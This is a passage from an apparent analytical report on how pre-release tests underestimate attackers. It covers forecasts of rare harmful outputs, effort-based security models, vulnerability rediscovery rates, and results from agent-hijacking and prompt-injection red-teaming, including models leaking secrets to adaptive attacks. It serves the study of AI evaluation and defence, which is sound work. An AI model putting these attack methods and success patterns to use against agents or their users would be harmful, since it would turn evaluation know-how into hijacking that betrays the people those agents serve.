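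In the same example, it hardly matters whose profile applies if the evaluators split their 500 hours evenly. They would then make 1.3 discoveries in the next 100 hours, and the attacker would make 1.1. Even the lopsided team would leave only 1.6 discoveries in B if it worked for 5,000 hours. The Purdue and 1996 results are therefore compatible if the system in the 1996 study had few badly neglected regions. That is a guess, but it fits the dependence on testing that Pasquini and colleagues reported. It also fits Bishop's scale factors, since evenly spread testing made his bound insensitive to a change in use. Bishop showed, however, that real programs rarely allow perfectly even testing, because loops, shared subroutines and linked decisions prevent testers from setting the use of each part separately.

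Neither the simulation nor the case study provides a correction factor for elicitation. Both concern errors in estimating a profile, and an attacker's methods may differ from an evaluator's by much more than customers' habits differ from an engineer's estimate of them. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of US defence systems, reports that operational tests, which are run under realistic conditions, tend to give considerably lower reliability estimates than the developmental tests before them.

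### Forecasting the worst of many queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecast that resembles a growth curve but uses more information from each test. It uses a set of queries small enough to test before release to predict failures among the huge number a model receives afterward. An ordinary test records whether the model gave a harmful answer, but Jones and colleagues measured how likely each query was to produce one, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts.

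They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For each of the highest scores, they take the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that these logarithms lie close to a straight line when plotted against the scores. They fit a line to the points for the ten highest scores and extend it, so with 1,000 test queries they can estimate the score of the one query in 100,000 that is most likely to work.

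To illustrate what the line implies with invented numbers, suppose the most effective of 100 queries works once in 10⁸ attempts, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the best of 10,000 will work once in a hundred attempts and the best of 100,000 once in ten. Testers would have had reason to expect these success rates even if they saw only refusals among the first thousand queries.

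The main experiments concerned instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Using Anthropic models from 2024, Jones and colleagues took samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the probability that the most effective of up to 90,000 queries would succeed. Their forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. Overall, the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

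Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes a single calculation. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. Three times out of four, they correctly predicted when the best query would work more than half the time. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries, which can be high even if no single query works well.

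All this assumes, as Jones and colleagues state openly, that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. In the misuse experiments, one model generated both sets from one kind of instruction, and the simulated adversaries did not adapt to the answers. The results therefore show that a small sample can predict a much larger sample of the same effort. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often resemble future ones, and suggest collecting test queries from earlier use or a small public trial. They acknowledge that adversaries may change their queries in response to the model and that users may take up new applications.

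Another of their experiments shows how much the source of the queries matters. They gave a red team a fixed budget for queries written by either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, Sonnet's best query was more effective for a given number of queries and improved faster as that number grew, but Haiku could write ten times as many for the same money and did better within the budget. The two models had different growth curves, though the target was the same. The forecasts picked the model that did better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. When the two results differed by more than a factor of a hundred, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

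### Follow-up work in 2026

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast directly on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The test and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so a shared source was not enough to make the forecast accurate.

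A small sample may contain no examples of a rare, dangerous kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum constructed such a case using a game in which a model must keep a password secret, with computer-optimised attacks making up only 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When they instead drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if deployment is large enough. An effort profile that is nearly right on average could therefore still miss the most dangerous attack.

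They responded by fine-tuning the model so that the forecast fitted it better. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. The training also worked with the mismatched password prompts, but it needed samples from the deployment distribution, which is a serious obstacle when an attacker creates that distribution in private. If the attacker can fine-tune the model too, the forecast may no longer describe the version in use.

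Other researchers have worked on parts of the calculation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method that uses less computation to estimate how often a given query produces harm. The method samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then reweights them to match the original. It only produces estimates for queries that somebody has already supplied. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared estimators on small models and found that the best choice depends on how heavily overestimates and underestimates are penalized. Methods that tend to overestimate did better when the penalties were unequal.

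Testers can also take queries from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes running a new model on the openings of past conversations to estimate how it will behave once released. This resembles Musa's advice to take a profile from an earlier release, and it seems well suited to predicting failures in ordinary use. But the forecasts depend on the sampled conversations, and new applications, tools or events can make later ones different. Testers could use importance sampling to examine more of the suspicious conversations, but this would not reveal a danger that arises only when the new model can do something the old conversations never required.

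## Human attackers on ordinary software

Past conversations can help predict how ordinary users will treat a new model, but attackers change what they do when something fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether reliability theory could account for this. They wanted to measure a system's security by how well it held up under attack. Official ratings at the time, such as those in the US Defense Department's Orange Book, graded the safeguards designers had built in. A higher grade might mean that a system was harder to break into, but nobody could tell from the grade how much harder.

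### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers usually measure the time until a failure. This makes little sense for deliberate attacks, because a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with the attacker's effort, which combines money, hours, experience and ability. Effort includes work that never touches the target, such as practising on a similar system. It can also include a bribe, which takes hardly any time and is measured by the size of the payment.

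If E is the effort it takes to achieve the next breach, the security function is

R(e) = P(E > e)

R is the probability that the system withstands a given amount of attack effort. Suppose that R is 90% for 1,000 hours of skilled work. If attackers spend 1,000 hours a year, the chance of a breach in that year is 10%. If they spend 10,000 hours, and each thousand is as likely to succeed as the one before, the chance is 65%. To state a risk per year, the owner needs a forecast of the attackers' effort as well as R. Littlewood and colleagues did not attempt that forecast, partly because the data are hard to get, and treated security as resistance to a stated amount of effort.

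The owner and the attacker will usually assign different probabilities to the same breach, and both can be reasonable. Even an owner who knew every weakness in his system would not know which attacks were coming, and the attacker who chooses them doesn't know which will work. Suppose a building has ten doors, one of them unlocked. An owner who knows this and thinks a burglar will try a single door at random puts the chance of a break-in at 10%. The burglar has already picked her door, and if half the doors she has tried on that street were unlocked, she may put the chance at 50%.

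AI evaluators don't know what attackers will try. They also don't know what will work, because nobody has a list of everything a model can do. Littlewood and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for system owners. They imagine an observer who records every breach during a test, including those the owner misses. An owner who learned that he had missed half of them could correct his later estimates, provided that the test resembled real attacks. Evaluators could try to measure what they miss in a similar way, by testing a model whose hidden abilities somebody else already knew.

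### How the odds change as attackers keep trying

The chance of a breach per unit of further effort, given that there has been none so far, is the hazard rate:

h(e) = f(e)/R(e)

where f is the probability density of E. In the simplest case the hazard rate is a constant λ, and R(e) = e^(−λe). With λ at 0.01 per hour, the system has a 37% chance of lasting 100 hours. If it does, it has the same 37% chance of lasting another 100.

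Littlewood and colleagues suggest that the rate could fall if attackers start with the ideas they think most promising, or rise if they learn from their failures. Someone who works through a list of 1,000 possible passwords, one of which is right, has a 1-in-1,000 chance on the first guess and a 1-in-100 chance after 900 failures. To an owner who counts only breaches, those 900 failures look like a good security record, but the attacker could sell what she has learned to somebody else. The two effects might roughly cancel, leaving the rate constant. R may never fall to zero, since some systems might withstand any amount of effort.

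Adding up the efforts of several attackers is harder still. If they worked independently, at random and equally well, only their total effort would matter, and R would be e^(−λΣeᵢ), where eᵢ is the effort of attacker i. A thousand people spending ten hours each would be exactly as dangerous as one person spending 10,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues call this approach very naive. Suppose there are ten well-known methods and each takes an hour. The thousand people may all spend their ten hours on the same ten methods, while the one person finishes the list and has 9,990 hours left to look for something new. If the thousand people each had a different idea, however, they could try far more methods than any individual. Littlewood and colleagues ask whether cooperating attackers might do better by deliberately choosing different methods, a question that evaluators with several teams could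 also ask about themselves.

### A profile that keeps moving

Littlewood and colleagues argue that security never has the fixed operational profile that reliability engineers rely on, because attackers learn. An attacker who has exhausted one line of attack gives it up, so its share of the attempts falls. She may then invent an attack that exploits a peculiarity of the system and that neither she nor the owner had imagined. The probability of that attack was effectively zero when she started but no longer is. In the reactor calculation, this would make the scale factor S infinite, because demands would arrive in a class that had received no tests. Software engineers can in principle list every possible input, even if the list is impracticably long. Littlewood and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could list every possible attack, even in principle.

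They then doubted how much this mattered. To the owner, an attack that nobody had imagined looks much like an input that engineers could have foreseen but didn't, because he had thought of neither. In a footnote, they suggested that nature might even produce bigger surprises than human attackers, because people share so much of their culture. They concluded that inventive attackers may not rule out treating security probabilistically, but are a reason to be wary of the details and to run experiments.

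The doubt seems right, within limits. An owner can use probability to express his uncertainty about attacks he cannot list, but he can't get the numbers by sampling last year's attacks or his own team's tests, the way Musa's testers could take rates of use from an earlier release. How much this matters depends on who is attacking. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that if many people attack in turn, each making only a small effort, the owner might be justified in expecting breaches at a constant rate. That fits a public website attacked by passing amateurs better than a company targeted by one determined group.

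### Students against 22 workstations

Two of the same researchers worked with colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology to test whether they could measure attacking effort in practice. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a seven-week pilot that began in February 1993. The target was a network of 22 workstations and a shared file server, which other people kept using as normal. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. Each had an ordinary user account and physical access to the workstations. They had to work alone and report each attack, the effort it took and what they gained. The researchers chose a system with only modest protection because they worried that otherwise nobody would break in.

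Twenty-two students came to the briefing and 13 took part. They submitted 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. These counts are rough because the students disagreed about what counted as a single attack or a breach. About two-thirds of the methods were standard ones that the students already knew or that relied on existing software. All nine students who tried the most common method succeeded, and seven of them went on to gain full control of the system.

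The effort records were much less satisfactory. Some students reported only their time at the keyboard, not their planning, and many filled in their forms long afterwards. Others worked on several attacks at once and found it hard to divide their hours among them. When a student used a ready-made program, the form recorded the hours spent setting it up but not its author's work. Olovsson and colleagues found no way to combine knowledge, working time and computer time into a single number. An AI evaluation that reports only staff hours or only tokens doesn't have to combine different measures, but it leaves out most of the effort.

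The reports became rarer although nobody had made the system safe. Very few students tried further methods after one or two breaches, and some gave up because taking control of the server had been disappointingly easy. After about five weeks there was so little activity that the organisers announced a closing date, hoping to revive it. The attackers had mostly lost interest, but on a plot of reports by calendar date, the early rush and later decline would look like what happens when testers are running out of faults to find.

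The system's administrator knew the experiment was going on but barely noticed it. The only action he definitely took in response to an attacker was restoring a password that one of them had changed. He also shut the system down a few times because of heavy loads, some of which came from the students' programs. An effort profile based on what he saw would have left out nearly everything the students did.

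### Quiet spells in three phases

The Chalmers group ran further experiments, including one in which undergraduates attacked a network of personal computers (Gustafson, Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996, *On the modelling of preventive security*). From data of this kind, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, hypothesized that attackers first learn about the system, then work through standard attacks, and finally try to invent new ones. They considered breaches unlikely in the learning phase and attributed any that occurred to luck. In their account, breaches are considerably more likely during the standard attacks and become less likely again in the innovative phase.

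During the standard attacks, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution, as a constant hazard rate would produce. Jonsson and Olovsson took this as a sign that traditional reliability methods might work for that phase. The finding fits Littlewood's suggestion that opposing tendencies could cancel, but it covers only the middle of the process, and the pilot had shown that students' records of their own time could be unreliable.

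If the hypothesis is right, what a period with few breaches shows about a system's security depends on when it happens. While attackers are still learning, it is very weak evidence of security, because they have hardly begun to test the system and the rate of breaches is about to rise. An evaluation team that has just received an unfamiliar model may still be learning when its deadline arrives.

A long gap between breaches during the standard attacks is much better evidence. Suppose attackers in this phase average one breach every five hours. They would go 15 hours without one only 5% of the time, so such a gap suggests that the known methods have stopped working. The evaluators can then draw useful conclusions about attackers who would use the same methods.

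In the innovative phase, long periods without a breach are normal. If a new idea succeeds once every 500 hours on average, attackers will go 15 hours without a breach 97% of the time and 100 hours without one 82% of the time. The system could still have a serious weakness. Once somebody finds it and publishes the method, that method becomes a standard attack.

A list of successes doesn't show which phase a team has reached. To find out, evaluators would need to record which known methods they had finished trying and how many hours they had spent on new ones.

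Students are probably a fair guide to the order in which attackers try methods, since professionals also have reason to start with easy, familiar ones. Their success rates are a less reliable guide. A professional knows more methods to begin with, so an attack that a student would have to invent may be routine, and the standard phase would last longer. Many of the students treated control of the server as the final goal, whereas a professional might only then start looking for the information they wanted. The students also risked nothing if the administrator noticed them, so the pilot could not measure how much effort real attackers spend on hiding. On the other hand, the students began with accounts and physical access that an outsider would first have to obtain.

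The pilot provides the least evidence about how attackers invent new methods, because the students generally did not try anything entirely outside their imagination at the start. Olovsson and colleagues proposed using more expert attackers and better-protected systems in later experiments, although they expected this to produce fewer breaches and so less data. They also said that models built from data on weaker attackers might fit stronger ones, but they could not test this in the pilot.

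### Would a defender find the same flaw?

Two groups with the same skills and methods can still find different things. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated this by imagining a product as large as Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can spare 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of staff with PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

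If testers come across each bug at random and at a constant rate, their chance of finding a particular one in H hours is

1 − e^(−H/T)

where T is the average time it takes to find. For Paddy this is about one in a million for each bug, so he can expect to find one bug a year. For Brian, H/T is 0.01 and the chance is 1.0%. He finds about 9,950 bugs in the first year, and there is a 99% chance that Paddy's is not among them.

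Anderson himself calculates that Brian will find 100,000 bugs and have a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Both figures are ten times too high for the hours Anderson states, and would be about right if Brian had 100 million hours a year. Anderson also writes that Brian will have found the bug after ten years, but the formula gives a 9.5% chance by then, and Brian would need about 69 years to reach a 50% chance. The corrected figures strengthen Anderson's case, because after ten years Paddy can expect to have found ten bugs, and Brian will be unaware of about nine of them.

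The result depends heavily on how rare the flaws are. The next table leaves both men's hours unchanged but makes the flaws fewer and easier to find, so that Paddy always finds about one a year.

| Flaws in the product | Average hours to find each | Chance that Brian finds Paddy's flaw in 1 year | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 100,000,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
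| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Brian has 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy in every row, but this advantage barely helps him in the top row and nearly decides the outcome in the bottom one. Anderson considers several things that could help the defender. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 helpers, or other attackers to trade with, though that is still far less effort than Brian's. A single fix might remove many bugs at once. Engineers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to test thoroughly, though Anderson doubted that commercial pressures would let them.

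The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find, and that both men find the same ones hard. Suppose instead that 10,000 of the million flaws are a hundred times easier to find than the rest. In a year, Paddy would find about one easy flaw and one hard one. Brian would have found only 1.6% of all the flaws, but he would have a 32% chance of having found any given flaw that Paddy found. Discoveries overlap more when both sides find the same flaws easy. If the flaws easy for Paddy were especially hard for Brian, the overlap could be even smaller than in Anderson's example.

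### How often people rediscover the same flaw

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the American research organisation RAND estimated this overlap from real flaws. They obtained data from a private group that had collected exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, between 2002 and 2016. The 207 exploits they analysed used zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that were not yet public. They counted a collision when somebody outside the group independently found and disclosed the same flaw.

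CyberScoop reported a collision rate of 0.87% over 90 days, 5.7% over a year and 40% over 14 years. Putting 5.7% into Anderson's formula gives an H/T of 0.059, so outsiders would take about 17 years on average to find a particular flaw. This is only a rough guide because the three figures do not fit a constant rate of discovery. A constant rate that gave 5.7% after a year would give 1.4% after 90 days and 56% after 14 years.

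The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, according to The Intercept (2017), but about a quarter lasted a decade or more and another quarter less than 18 months. Neither severe flaws nor flaws in widely available programs disappeared sooner than others. The group therefore had no obvious way to tell which of its discoveries others would soon make.

The rate also depends on what happens to a flaw after its discovery. When somebody reports a flaw in a web browser, the developers normally fix it, so a second person may have only weeks to find it before it is gone from the current version. The flaws in RAND's data stayed secret, so other people could go on looking for them for years. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 6% of reported browser flaws had a second discoverer and that people had 60 days to find each one again. That 6% would look close to RAND's 5.7%, but it is equivalent to about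 31% over a year.

How often two groups find the same flaws also depends in part on how similar their efforts are. People who report bugs to the same company often want the same rewards and may use similar tools. A private group that builds exploits has a reason to look where others don't, since an exploit loses its value when somebody else reports the flaw. RAND's figure therefore can't be applied to evaluators and attackers in general.

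RAND's data also came from only one side. The blogger hboeck objects that nobody can calculate the overlap between groups without knowing what the others have found. Ablon and Bogart acknowledged that they would ideally have had similar data from adversaries. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy worry more about rivals who find flaws and keep them secret. If two intelligence services held the same flaw and neither disclosed it, RAND would have counted no collision. But many people who disclosed flaws would never have attacked anyone, so RAND's rate could overstate or understate what adversaries know.

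RAND's study predates AI tools that could search for flaws on a large scale, which could change the overlap considerably. Suppose such tools multiplied both Brian's and Paddy's hours by 100. Brian's chance of finding a given flaw within a year would rise from 1% to 63%. But Paddy would find 100 flaws instead of one, and Brian would miss about 37 of them, so Paddy would be far better off despite the much larger overlap. If the tools multiplied their hours by 1,000, Brian would find nearly every flaw, and Paddy could expect to hold only 0.05 flaws that Brian had missed. Giving both sides the same tool can therefore help the attacker at first and the defender once the tool is powerful enough. The overlap would also rise if both used the same model in the same way, because the same flaws would tend to be easy for both to find.

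A low rate of rediscovery is a more serious problem for defenders trying to block attacks on an AI model than for evaluators measuring what the model can do. Defenders usually have to know about a technique, or something very like it, to block it. Evaluators can use different techniques from the attackers, such as fine-tuning instead of clever prompts, and still get the right estimate if their best technique draws out as much of the capability as the attackers' best. Their estimate is too low only if the attackers find something that works better than anything the evaluators tried.

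## Agent hijacking tests before and after tailored attacks

In agent hijacking, an attacker plants text in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, web page or file. The agent treats the text as instructions and acts against its user, for instance by sending the user's files to a stranger.

A hijacking test measures how well a model resists attack, while a capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone gets it to try. Both understate the risk when attackers have better methods than the testers. Hijacking is a useful case because researchers can run weak and strong attacks on the same model and compare the results.

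### From 11% to 81%

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports such a comparison. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's counterpart to AISI. It tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has long since been superseded but was then among the best models at resisting hijacking. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich that gives agents simulated tools for office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. In each scenario, an agent working on a harmless task for its user comes across planted text telling it to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

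The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and AISI then developed attacks for this model, and the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and measured success on office tasks they had set aside. If they had measured success on the tasks they practised on, the 81% might have reflected quirks of those tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker could prepare one without knowing much about the victim's setup.

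The 11% was a fair estimate of the success rate for an attacker who used only the older attacks. The new Sonnet was also much more robust to those attacks than the previous version, so tests limited to them would have shown only an improvement. CAISI did not report how many red teamers took part or how long they worked, so it is unclear whether a hobbyist could have raised the rate from 11% to 81% in a weekend or whether that took a professional team.

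CAISI also tested repeated attempts. On a set of five harmful tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on one attempt and 80% of the time within 25. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance, virtually all of them would have succeeded within 25. The 20% that never did must be mostly cases where a single attempt had little chance, since even at 11% per attempt, only about one case in twenty would fail all 25 times. Repetition worked on the cases that were already vulnerable, and the others probably needed a different attack.

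### Attacks that respond to the defence

Testing is adaptive when the tester changes the attack in response to how a defence behaves, as real attackers do when they learn from failure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Against another, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time when the researchers simulated an attacker who knew exactly how it worked.

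Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, however much effort it took, so they assumed attackers had plenty of computing power. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This compares one search method with hundreds of people, so a typical participant may have done worse than the search.

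The length of a test can also change its result. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker adapted over hundreds of rounds as it tried to extract secrets from models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all their secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but eventually leaked all three of its secrets, so a ten-round test would have made it look safe by comparison. The only defence that held, through 15,000 attacks, checked the model's output in separate application code instead of relying on the model to protect itself.

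Some of the gap in success rates between fixed and adaptive attacks can come from the choice of cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that up to 50% of adaptive attacks succeeded against defences that fixed attacks rarely got past. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases.

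A large collection of successful attacks can also lack variety. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes researchers who attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool had produced 7,132 of them and the other 4,282. The most effective of three new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other. That is a difference of only eight cases in 40, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers suspect that the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few methods.

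### A competition with 464 participants

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., March 2026) reports the results of a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AISI, CAISI and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also hid it from the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded.

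Participants found successful attacks against every model. The attack success rate was highest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, and was 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Among Anthropic's models, it was 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. In the main rounds, participants found at least one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and on Opus 4.5 in 13.

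These percentages include all the failed attempts by beginners, so they are a poor guide to how often a prepared attacker would succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a separate Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks. The success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% for a single attempt, about nine times the competition's rate. It rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred.

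Newer models resist hijacking better, but their scores depend just as much on the test. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures for a Gray Swan benchmark on which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company. The rate for the previous Claude model, Opus 4.8, was 5.5%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But when Opus 4.8 worked as a coding agent without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reported that an adaptive automated attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, a higher rate than attackers on the Gray Swan benchmark achieved against the same model with 15.

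The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the formula for failure-free tests in the reactor case, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, and that limit applies only to attackers like those in the test.

### No plateau, but few independent ideas

The number of successful attacks in the competition rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) writes that there was "no sign of a plateau". The reliability growth curves described earlier flatten as testers run out of faults, but they count distinct discoveries, whereas the competition counted every success. A participant with a working method could use it on one target after another and add to the total each time, so the line might have stayed straight even if nobody had found a new method after the first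 week. The result shows that more attempts led to more successful attacks, but not how many methods remained undiscovered.

Most of the activity also came from a small part of the crowd. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of it, making about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios. The largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five families, including the largest, each came from a single participant. If the participant behind the largest family had not entered, the organisers might have missed the most widely useful attack in the competition.

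### Which attacks work on other models

After the competition, the researchers ran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks on every model. They left out scenarios that required processing images, which some models can't do. The table gives the results for attacks first found on six of the models.

| Model on which the attacks first worked | Number of attacks | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
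|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | Over 10% on every model except Opus 4.5 | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models | 0% |

Attacks that succeeded against robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is selection, since only strong attacks succeed against robust models. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that participants could adapt a method from one model to another during the competition, which may make transfer look easier than it is. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of attacks transferred in an earlier Gray Swan challenge.

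Evaluators who develop attacks on a weak model and stop once they work will therefore probably underestimate what attackers could do to a strong one. Replaying a collection of old attacks has the same problem. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks (1.6%) came from Opus 4.5, so most had never needed to beat a model that robust.

In the collection, 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had originally found 344 of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 had worked on it again, about 37% of the other attacks would also have worked, so Gemini 3 Pro does seem more robust against these attacks. But nobody in the competition had tailored an attack to Gemini 3 Pro, and the 16% may be no better a guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed than CAISI's 11% was.

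### What a prize rewards

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* gives the rules of a larger contest in 2025, with a prize pool of $171,800. Half the money went to the people who broke the most targets. Participants could score only once for each harmful behaviour on each model, and ties went to whoever was faster. Another $25,800 was for the first person to break a model on every behaviour in a round. These prizes encouraged participants to try a working method quickly on as many targets as possible, but gave them no financial reason to look for a second way to break the same target.

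The results fit those incentives. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes across 22 models and 44 behaviours. The top five participants tied at 924 successes each, and speed decided their order. That total equals 44 behaviours on 21 models, so they had probably run out of targets that counted. A participant in another of the company's contests recalls in *Gray Swan AI* that everyone tried to break as many models as they could as quickly as possible.

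Contest organisers can redirect effort by changing the rules. In Microsoft's email-hijacking contest, teams earned bonus points for solving levels that few others had solved, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025). This gives skilled people a reason to spend longer on hard targets. Awarding a prize for each new method, judged by how it works rather than how it is worded, would come closer to measuring what remains undiscovered.

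### Would a crowd find what a patient attacker finds?

CAISI, which helped to analyse the 2026 competition, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such events show better than fixed tests how defences will hold up against real adversaries. In some ways the participants had an easier task than those adversaries. They saw the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew the exact action they had to cause. The organisers asked for filters outside the model to be switched off, and participants could fail as often as they liked. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, or about once in 200 attempts, and a company might notice that many failed attacks.

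For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to attacks limited to one turn by the agent. This seems right with respect to the attacker's knowledge, but not skill or patience. A crowd's average success rate can be far below that of its best member, and better attackers may not have entered. In 24 of the 37 main scenarios, nobody broke Opus 4.5. If the 12,000 attempts against it were spread evenly, each scenario had about 320, and zero successes in 320 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.9% per attempt, even for the same crowd. An attacker who cares about only one of those scenarios could spend months on it.

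The rules exclude some attackers. Gray Swan bans automated tools on its platform, as well as participants from Russia, North Korea and Iran, three of the four countries that the Frontier Model Forum links to hacking groups already using AI agents. Entrants also let the company and its partners use and share whatever they submit. The 2026 prize pool came to less than $5 per successful attack, and the developers received the attacks on their own models. Someone who planned to use a method against a real target would do better to practise in private than to enter the competition.

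## Hacking tests repeated with more people and more compute

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) test, organisers hide a string of characters, called the flag, in a target such as a program, an encrypted file or a website. The solver has to find and exploit a weakness to read it. A submitted flag is either right or wrong, so researchers can give the same tasks to different teams, or allow one model more attempts, and compare the scores directly. People also compete in CTF contests, so researchers can compare models' results with theirs.

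### Higher scores on the same tasks

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 challenges from a competition for high-school students. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) uses it as an example of how far evaluators can underestimate a model. The original benchmark paper reported success rates of up to 40%. Palisade Research, the AI safety organisation where Petrov and Volkov work, then spent five weeks on elicitation and reached 92% with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

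Their other example is Meta's test CyberSecEval 2. Meta reported a success rate of 5% on buffer overflows, in which an attacker writes more data into a program's memory than the program has set aside for it, and 24% on more advanced memory attacks. Google's security team Project Zero raised these rates to 100% and 76% with what Petrov and Volkov call straightforward changes to the agent, the program that connects the model to its tools and returns their results.

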